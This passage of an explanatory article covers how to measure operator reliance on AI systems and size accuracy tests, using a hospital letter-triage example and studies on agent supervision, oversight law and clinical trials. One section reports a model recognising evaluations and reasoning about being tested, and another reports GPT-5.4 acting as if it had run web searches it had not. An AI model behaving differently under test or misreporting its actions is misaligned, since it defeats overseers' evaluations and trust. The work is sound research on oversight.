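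Some questions, such as whether to change careers, have no agreed correct answer. For these, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome, so they count it as overreliance when someone relies on the model and doesn't get the result they wanted. This gives researchers something to measure, but outcomes also depend on luck, so a person can follow sensible advice and fail or follow terrible advice and do well. It may also take weeks to learn the outcome. In a hospital, a specialist can usually tell whether a statement was correct, so checking the statements is better there.

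### What usage logs can show

After launch, the hospital's software can record how often clerks approve an output without changing it, how long they take and whether they open the letter. These measures cover real work and take almost no effort to collect. But nobody has recorded the right answers for these cases, so the hospital has to infer from the measures whether clerks are checking the outputs.

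The approval rate is the easiest measure to misread, because a high rate can reflect careless approval or mostly safe requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement from the AI company about its agent for writing software, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests are probably safe, as the announcement acknowledges, and if 97% of them were, a perfectly careful user would approve 97%. Some approvals may still be careless, since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue among users.

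At the hospital, a clerk who catches nine in ten of the system's mistakes and never overrules a correct mark approves 99.1% of marks, while a clerk who catches none approves 100%. Their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, and the second clerk could close that gap by wrongly overruling a few correct marks.

Review times are more informative, mainly when they are short. If reading a letter carefully takes three minutes and the log shows that a clerk approved most marks within ten seconds, the clerk didn't read those letters. A long review time is much weaker evidence of careful reading, since the clerk may have answered the telephone with the letter open. The hospital should look at the whole distribution of times, because a few very long reviews can make the average look acceptable. For language models that cite sources, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also tracking whether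 users click on the sources.

### How experienced users supervise an agent

An operator who supervises an agent can approve each action in advance or let it work and interrupt when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users of Claude Code do each. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

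Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when necessary. This is plausible, and a good reason not to treat automatic approval alone as proof that nobody is watching. But the interruption rate doesn't show what share of the agent's mistakes users catch, because the study doesn't count the mistakes they miss. Many interruptions also have other causes. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

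Experience may not explain the whole trend either. Claude Code originally required manual approval by default, so some of the increase may come from users changing the setting to suit their preferences, as Anthropic notes. People who complete 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the beginning. Now that automatic mode is the default on several plans, a further rise would be even harder to interpret. Any organisation that tracks reliance through its logs should record when it changes a default.

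Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. It found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which probably explains part of the gap. Complex tasks aren't necessarily riskier, so the figures don't show that people check less when mistakes matter more. The figures also depend on classifications by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which had no access to any review outside the logged exchange.

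A comparison among Anthropic's staff is more informative because it includes a measure of success. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less looks more reasonable when results are improving, but we can't tell from these figures how many of the remaining failures a person could have prevented.

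The study's data end in early 2026 and come mostly from programmers, who often discover mistakes quickly because the program fails to run. A clerk supervising a triage agent would get no such signal, so a low interruption rate at the hospital could mean either that the agent makes few mistakes or that nobody can see them.

### Choosing a measure

| What the organisation wants to know | What to measure | Main limitation |
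|---|---|---|
| How many of the system's mistakes do operators act on? | Error acceptance rate, using planted mistakes in normal work | Doesn't separate misleading advice from mistakes operators would have made anyway |
| Do operators give up right answers, or refuse good advice? | Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance | Needs a first answer, which can change behaviour |
| Do operators follow the system too often, or on the wrong cases? | Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Needs enough cases of each kind to estimate the ideal |
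| How far does advice move a numerical estimate? | Weight of advice | Ignores whether the advice was right |
| Do mistakes in long drafts survive review? | Share of wrong statements left in the final text | An expert has to check the drafts |
| Has actual reliance moved away from declared reliance? | Share of cases opened, review times and automatic approvals, followed over time | Doesn't show how many mistakes operators catch |
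| Do people still supervise an agent that runs by itself? | Interruption rate, together with automatic approvals | Misses mistakes that nobody notices |
| Why do operators rely on the system as they do? | Questionnaires and interviews | Predict behaviour poorly |

The error acceptance rate matters most for deciding how much evidence to require, because it is the figure used in the expected-harm formula. The hospital should measure it separately for each kind of wrong mark. Waiting for mistakes to occur naturally would take too long, since a nurse who reread 1,000 randomly chosen letters from the slow queue would find only about two mistakes.

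Logs are better suited to detecting changes between these tests. If the clerk used to open every letter and now opens half, the hospital can tell that the old measurement no longer applies, even without knowing the exact acceptance rate.

The hospital also has to plant enough mistakes. If a clerk accepts 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. Until it has tested more, the hospital should plan for the upper end of that range.

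## Turning reliance into an error limit and a test size

Once the hospital knows what share of the system's mistakes its clerks accept, it can rearrange the expected-harm formula to find how accurate the system has to be:

Highest allowed error rate = tolerable harm per year / (number of outputs × error acceptance rate × chance that an accepted error does harm)

With a tolerance of 10 harmed patients a year, this gives the earlier limits of 1% if the clerks read every letter, 0.2% if they skim, and 0.1% if nobody opens them.

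The hospital has to choose the figure of 10 because statistics can't determine it. On the earlier figures, sorting by hand harms 300 patients a year, so a manager could argue that any system that harms fewer is an improvement. With a tolerance of 300, the error limit would be 3% even if no clerk read anything.

Uncertainty about the acceptance rate makes the limit uncertain too. For the clerk who accepted 12 of 20 planted mistakes, the measured rate of 60% gives a limit of 0.17%, while the upper end of the plausible range, 78%, gives a stricter limit of 0.13%.

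### How many error-free tests a limit requires

Suppose a system's true error rate is p. The chance that it marks one randomly chosen letter correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it marks n such letters correctly in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants a system whose error rate is at or above the limit to have at most a 5% chance of doing this:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of error-free tests:

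n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, n is roughly 3/p.

| Share of mistakes clerks accept | Highest allowed error rate | Error-free letters needed | Shortcut (3/p) | Time to grade them at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 299 | 300 | 15 hours |
| 50% | 0.2% | 1,497 | 1,500 | 75 hours |
| 100% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 150 hours |

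Ten times the reliance therefore requires a test about ten times as large. A hospital this size could manage even the largest of these tests, which would take one specialist about four weeks.

Passing at 95% confidence means that a system outside the limit would pass at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the system is within its limit. The hospital could choose another confidence level. Kalra and Paddock (2016) apply the same formula to self-driving cars in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, and note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. For the 0.1% limit, 50% confidence would take 693 letters and 99% would take 4,603.

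These figures count all mistakes equally, but the hospital can set a separate limit for overlooked urgent patients. If nobody reads the letters and 40% of overlooked cases lead to harm, a limit of 10 harmed patients a year allows 25 misses among the year's 10,000 urgent letters, or 0.25%. To show that the system meets this limit, the hospital would need to test it on about 1,200 urgent letters without a miss. A random sample would need about 12,000 letters to include that many urgent ones, so the hospital can test far fewer by choosing letters from the records of patients who turned out to need urgent care.

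### Why a system inside its limit can still fail

The zero-failure test reliably rejects systems that exceed the error limit, but it also rejects many that meet it. With a limit of 1%, a system that gets 0.9% of letters wrong has only a 7% chance of marking 299 letters without a mistake. One that gets 0.5% wrong, half the limit, has a 22% chance. To pass 95% of the time, a system would need an error rate almost 60 times lower than the limit.

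The hospital can make the test fairer by allowing some errors and using more letters. It then needs enough letters that a system with an error rate exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The table shows the results for a limit of 1%.

| Errors allowed | Letters needed | Chance that a system with a 0.5% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |
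| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |
| 20 | 2,902 | 94% |

A system whose error rate is exactly at the limit is equally likely to pass any of these tests. The larger tests are less likely to fail a good system, which protects its vendor and the patients who would benefit from it. A limit of 0.1% requires about ten times as many letters, so a test that allows 20 errors needs about 29,000 letters and 1,450 hours of grading. The hospital might reasonably choose the small test if it expects the system's error rate to be far below the limit, and the larger one if it expects the rate to be close to the limit.

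It has to choose the test size before it starts. If it plans for 299 letters, finds a mistake and then extends the test to 473, it gives a bad system a second chance to pass. Testing several products causes a similar problem. If five vendors each offer a system with an error rate exactly at the limit, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the test letters are a random sample of the letters the system will receive. Suppose the system gets 0.05% of short letters wrong and 0.5% of long ones. If a tenth of the test letters are long, its expected error rate in the test is 0.095%, just under the 0.1% limit. If 40% of the letters in routine use are long, its expected error rate there is 0.23%, more than twice the limit. A larger test with the same mixture would estimate the 0.095% rate more precisely but would not reveal the higher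 rate in routine use.

The formula also counts every letter as independent evidence. Suppose the 3,000 test letters come from 100 family doctors, 30 from each, and every doctor uses a personal template. A system that can read one letter from a doctor can probably read the other 29, so those add less information than letters from 29 other doctors would. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation between them. With r = 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, and the 3,000 letters provide about as much information as 770 independent ones. An error-free result would then support a limit of about 0.4% instead of 0.1%, though the correction is only approximate for rare errors. Collecting three letters from each of 1,000 doctors would avoid most of the loss.

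Graders make mistakes too. If a specialist notices only 80% of the system's wrong marks, the hospital needs 3,750 error-free letters instead of 3,000. Wrongly objecting to correct marks does more damage to a zero-failure test, because a specialist who does this for one correct mark in 200 will report about 15 errors in 3,000 letters even if the system is perfect. A second specialist should therefore review every reported error, along with a sample of the letters the first one passed.

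Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had the company's model GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of the records from real use. Most of the tests seemed to be identifiable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

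A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included references to being evaluated for alignment in 26.8% of cases in tests designed to reveal scheming, and in no cases in tests of ability. The hospital can reduce the risk that the system notices a test and acts on it by sending test letters through the same software as live ones, in the same format, with nothing to mark them as a test.

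### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues also tried to solve several of these problems at once with a method called Deployment Simulation. They took past conversations between people and an older model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. A new model then wrote the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as presenting invented facts as true or claiming to have finished a task. The researchers used the share of replies with each behaviour to forecast how often it would occur after release. Once the new model was in use, they applied the same checks to real conversations and compared the rates.

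OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) summarizes a study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7.

Some forecasts were much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. If so, the problem is one of engineering, which is more encouraging than if users had changed what they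 asked for.

The method was most useful when behaviour changed. It correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes that were at least 1.5-fold, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests on deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each behaviour would be as common as in the previous model. The method came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

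OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. According to the paper, the researchers registered forecasts before the March release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The April forecasts are a fair test of the method, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide whether to release the model.

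The same model did the checking before and after release, so comparing the forecast with the measured rate can't reveal what that model misses. If it never detected a certain kind of lie, both would be zero and the forecast would look perfect. For some behaviours, the checks also depend on a model's written reasoning, which might be less legible in later models.

A hospital that tests a system on last year's letters is already doing something similar. OpenAI's results show how far off such a test can be, even with hundreds of thousands of cases. If the hospital measures an error rate of 0.08% against a limit of 0.1%, and the test is off by a factor of 1.5, the true rate could be 0.12%. The factor may well be smaller for referral letters, because they vary less than ChatGPT conversations and the system doesn't need to browse the web. The hospital can find out by comparing the error rate it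 forecast with the rate in the first months of use.

The hospital can't use OpenAI's forecasts instead. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and traffic from companies that build the models into their own software, which together cover most of the ways a hospital would use a model. The forecasts also describe only what the model writes, so the hospital would still have to measure its clerks' acceptance rate.

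Outside auditors usually can't access private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Old public data can still give a rough idea of which problems are common.

Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and send requests, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers used another model to simulate the agent's tool responses for 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could also consult resources such as the original session, a copy of the code and past tool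 responses. That shows the sessions looked real to one model, which is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of how often the agent misbehaves.

OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for must be more common than that to be detected. With about 700,000 real conversations from GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues calculated that they could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about one in 35,000. This calculation assumes that the conversations are independent and that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times.

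### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems need error limits far below these floors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit fails on average once in about 10 billion hours, so testers would have to run a single copy for 1.14 million years to expect one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

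Repairing the software whenever it fails, then predicting its reliability from the trend, doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to data from an experimental program. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If an input arrives once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes only 1.3 years. Referral letters arrive slowly enough for this to help, but someone has to establish the right answer for each one. To show that the system fails on fewer than one letter in a million, the hospital would need three million graded letters. It would take 30 years to receive that many, and grading them at three minutes each would take 150,000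 hours of a specialist's time.

Kalra and Paddock reach a similar conclusion about cars. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If deaths do occur, estimating a rate like this to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

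The robotaxi company Waymo has since nearly covered the smaller distance, with over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. This doesn't complete Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires a record without deaths and an unchanging system. Waymo's safety data combine many software releases and count deaths together with serious injuries. Waymo also collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers, so it could not have had the evidence before deciding to launch.

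Testing for more common harms takes far fewer miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by the US road-safety institute IIHS, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles.

### What to use when testing runs out

These calculations treat test results as the only evidence. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a message in which the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini accepts Kalra and Paddock's conclusion on that condition. Other evidence can shorten a test. Suppose that, from another hospital's experience, the managers think there is an 80% chance that the system gets 0.02% of letters wrong and a 20% chance that it gets 0.2% wrong. The system would mark 1,000 letters without error 82% of the time at the lower rate and 14% of the time at the higher rate. After an error-free test of that size, which uses a third of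 the letters that the 0.1% limit would normally require, the chance that the system has the lower rate rises to 96%.

How much testing this saves depends entirely on the managers' first estimate. If they had started from even odds, they would have been only 86% sure after the same test. For failures as rare as one in a billion, a feasible test barely changes the odds, so nearly all the confidence has to come from another source, such as a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. No comparable proof is available for a language model's judgement about a referral letter.

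Using two systems is another answer, but it helps less than it might because systems tend to fail on the same difficult cases. If two systems each get 1% of letters wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only one letter in 10,000. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. The hospital's two systems might both overlook weight loss in a letter about knee pain, and in the worst case they would be wrong together on 1% of letters.

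A second system can still help, but the hospital has to measure how often both systems fail on the same letter. Showing that this happens in fewer than one letter in 10,000 takes about 30,000 letters, as many as for a single system with that limit. The clerk is also a backup check, and the hospital can use planted mistakes to measure how often the clerk misses the system's mistakes. This works only if the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones.

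The hospital can also limit its use of the system until it has enough evidence. If it lets the system sort only 20,000 letters a year without a clerk, the error limit for those letters rises from 0.1% to 0.5% and the test shrinks from 3,000 letters to 600. Or it could guarantee that nobody in the slow queue waits more than four weeks. If that halved the chance that an accepted mistake harms a patient, the error limit would double.

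Monitoring adds evidence after launch, including during a gradual roll-out. Waymo makes its safety case before it releases a new version and uses crash data as a later check on its methods. At the hospital, a nurse who rereads 60 randomly chosen letters a week will have graded 3,000 real letters within a year, and can correct any mistakes found. Gathering evidence this way is reasonable when the hospital can tolerate a few failures while it learns. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the hospital should not let the system act alone, because monitoring reveals a problem only after the harm is done.

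## Testing operators and the system together

If a hospital's clerks catch nine in ten of its AI system's mistakes, the hospital can tolerate ten times as many mistakes from the system as it could if nobody checked, and it needs a test only a tenth the size. The clerks' checking therefore helps the hospital's application as much as a tenfold improvement in the software would. The hospital would want evidence if a vendor claimed an improvement that large, and it has just as much reason to want evidence of how many mistakes its clerks catch.

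### Green's objection to human oversight

Governments often take it on trust that people can check an algorithm's decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that give people a role in checking public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. None required anyone to test beforehand whether people could do the checking.

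Green argues that these policies mistakenly assume most people can tell which outputs are wrong. People struggle to do this, so their corrections often make matters worse. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges tend to make the opposite mistake of overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raises detention rates.

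Green argues that the policies also cause harm, because they make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame to whoever operates it. When police in Detroit arrested a man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A clerk with 72 seconds for each letter could be blamed in the same way.

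Green would keep people involved but require an agency to show by experiment, before adopting an algorithm, that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The agency would first test laypeople in a laboratory, which is a cheap way to discover what goes wrong, then test practitioners, and keep monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan.

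This applies the reliance rule to the overseer, and it holds even if the evidence against human review is less one-sided than Green suggests. Green cites one exception, a child-welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Judges and child-welfare workers also have to assess predictions about what someone will do, which nobody can look up. The clerk's job is easier in that respect because the evidence is usually in the letter.

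### Can better design fix the problem?

Other researchers think organisations get poor oversight because they design the job badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on a theory that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough information to judge it, the self-control to stay attentive and act, and suitable intentions. A clerk who sees only a two-line summary lacks information, and one whose manager rewards speed may not intend to check carefully. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors who oversaw an AI system, treats badly designed work as itself a failure of oversight.

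Some design changes do seem to help. Green accepts that asking people for a decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve the result. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Both findings support withholding the system's mark until the clerk has entered a view.

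Other changes make people faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent. With the existing display, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors sooner and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A hospital that judged such a redesign only by review times and a staff survey would miss this lack of improvement in accuracy.

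Each organisation therefore has to test with its own staff whether design can make human review effective. European law doesn't clearly require this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system, stay aware of automation bias and override outputs. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways to check compliance. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training and that there is a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers work for a set time and count how many wrong outputs they detect and correct. The hospital could pass the checklist even with a clerk who accepts 60% of the system's mistakes.

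The second method needs right answers to compare with. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that for many decisions nobody can establish the true, unbiased outcome, which makes it hard to prove that an overseer deferred too much. The hospital has less of this problem, since a specialist can usually say whether a letter was urgent.

### When people and AI do better together

A clerk's review is worth having only if the clerk and the system together do better than the system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. It expressed each of 370 comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the spread of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever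 did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. When the people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to doubt the AI.

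The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI reduced performance on decisions among fixed options (g = −0.27) and improved it on creative tasks such as writing (g = 0.19), though the improvement could be due to chance. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

Having a clerk check the system's sorting could make the hospital's patients safer even if it makes the sorting less accurate. On these results, the combination would probably be less accurate than the system alone, because sorting letters is a choice between fixed options and the system is right 99% of the time, against 90% for the clerk. But most of the experiments scored average performance, and the hospital cares more about some mistakes than others. Suppose a clerk catches 180 of the 200 urgent patients the system overlooks each year, but also wrongly moves 1% of the correctly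 marked routine letters (892) into the urgent queue. The clerk makes more errors than they fix, but if 40% of overlooked patients and 2.5% of needless urgent bookings lead to harm, as assumed earlier, the clerk prevents 72 cases of harm and causes 22.

Results with newer models are similar on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier review's, so the difference between the reviews isn't evidence that human-AI combinations have got worse. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found no advantage for physicians with AI over the better of the physician or the AI alone.

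The comparison with the better of the two uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, and the authors checked 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. The review also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which usually appear well after the models they test. If the earlier pattern holds, human reviewers should be less useful on average with today's stronger models, because these models outperform people on more tasks. The most encouraging finding is that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comes from an exploratory analysis, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

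The hospital can't learn from either review how often its clerks will accept a wrong mark, because an average score mixes cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. Researchers separate the two by deliberately including errors in the advice.

### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of this kind, run from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output. They randomly assigned half to receive flawed advice and half to a control group.

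In Lahore University of Management Sciences' trial *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, every physician had 75 minutes to diagnose the same six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, ordinary reference sources, both or neither. The control group got unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them. The cases came in random order so that participants couldn't detect a pattern.

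Three reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in then scored the answers. Under the plan registered before the trial began, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earn credit for naming plausible diagnoses, giving the evidence for and against each, and proposing sensible next steps. A physician could therefore lose marks for bad reasoning even with the right diagnosis.

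Physicians offered unaltered advice from the model scored 84.9% on average, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). First-choice diagnoses were correct 90.5% of the time in the unaltered-advice group and 76.1% of the time in the flawed-advice group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Using the model was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

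These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because only three of the six cases in the flawed group had one. If those physicians did as well as the control group on the three clean cases, their rate of correct first-choice diagnoses would have been about 37 percentage points below the control group's on the three cases with errors.

The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. Because all the physicians were trained and had the language model, it doesn't show whether the training helped or whether physicians diagnose worse with a model than without one. It also doesn't report how often physicians accepted the model's errors, and those who reached a wrong diagnosis may not have copied it from the model.

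Experienced operators are less likely to be misled by a system's errors, but their experience is not a reliable safeguard. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

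### How the hospital could run its own

The hospital should recruit the clerks who will do the work, including temporary staff, since volunteers may be unusually careful. The planted mistakes should be as hard to spot as the real ones. Flipping the marks on random urgent letters will produce mostly glaring errors. Based on the earlier figures for the newer system, a trial with only glaring mistakes would give an acceptance rate of 5% when the true rate was 49%.

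The system's own failures are a better source of test letters. It overlooks 2% of urgent cases, so running it on 5,000 past urgent letters should produce about 100 genuine mistakes. The hospital can change the names and dates and slip these letters into the clerks' normal queue, where they put no current patient at risk. If it plants one letter in every 400, close to the natural rate in the slow queue, planting all 100 would take 40,000 letters, or about five months. If the clerks accepted ten of the 100 mistakes, the true share they miss would plausibly lie between 6% and 17%.

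The right control group depends on the claim. To show that the clerks improve the results, the hospital has to compare their decisions with the system's marks alone, which requires no extra testing because the software has already marked every letter. To show how the marks affect the clerks' judgement, it also needs clerks who sort similar letters without seeing any marks. In each case it should count both the correct marks that clerks overrule and the wrong ones they accept.

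A trial this long is expensive. Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) argue in *"Minimum Necessary Rigor" in empirically evaluating human–AI work systems* that testing a prototype can't require a long series of large experiments. They are right about early tests, because a trial can be large enough to refute a claim even if it is too small to prove it. If the clerk accepts 12 of 20 planted mistakes, that is enough to reject an application that assumes clerks accept 10%. The hospital can run the small trial first and pay for the long one only if the clerks pass.

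If they pass that too, the hospital may use 17%, the upper end of the measured range, in its expected-harm calculation, which gives an error limit of about 0.6%. The credit applies to the tested version of the system, with the same screen, staffing and kinds of letters. It wouldn't cover a neighbouring hospital whose clerks also answer the telephone.

### A trial that counted missed cancers

Planted errors measure one step between a mistake and the harm it causes. The Swedish MASAI trial measured the harm itself by counting the cancers that a whole screening programme missed. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, software scored each image for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

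*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading in 2021 and 2022. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
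|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The counts of cancers found at screening come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

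In the headline of its announcement, Lund University promised fewer missed cancers, which the trial did not establish. The researchers set out to show that the AI group's rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% above the standard rate. The measured rate was 12% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end was just within the 20% limit, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading, but not whether it misses fewer cancers.

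The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. The next screening round would probably have found many of the others, so finding them sooner may mean earlier treatment. Some might never have harmed the woman, but they still count towards sensitivity.

Even so, this is much stronger evidence for a deployment decision than a laboratory trial. The mistakes were the software's own, the radiologists were doing their jobs, and the result includes the effect of however much they deferred to the software. A screening programme could use it to justify dropping the second reading for low-risk images, provided it used the same software and the same rule for choosing who gets two readers. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases* (Pickover, 2026) reports supporting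 evidence from two large British trials, in one of which AI could raise detection by 10.4% compared with human-only review.

MASAI wouldn't justify removing radiologists entirely, because at least one read every image, as one of its authors points out in the announcement ecancer published. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) lists the use of a single mammography vendor among the trial's limitations, so a clinic with different equipment would need some evidence of its own. The trial also had no group in which the software worked alone, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people often worsen the results of an AI system that is stronger than they are. However, its division of labour is the kind that did better in *AutoAnalysis*.

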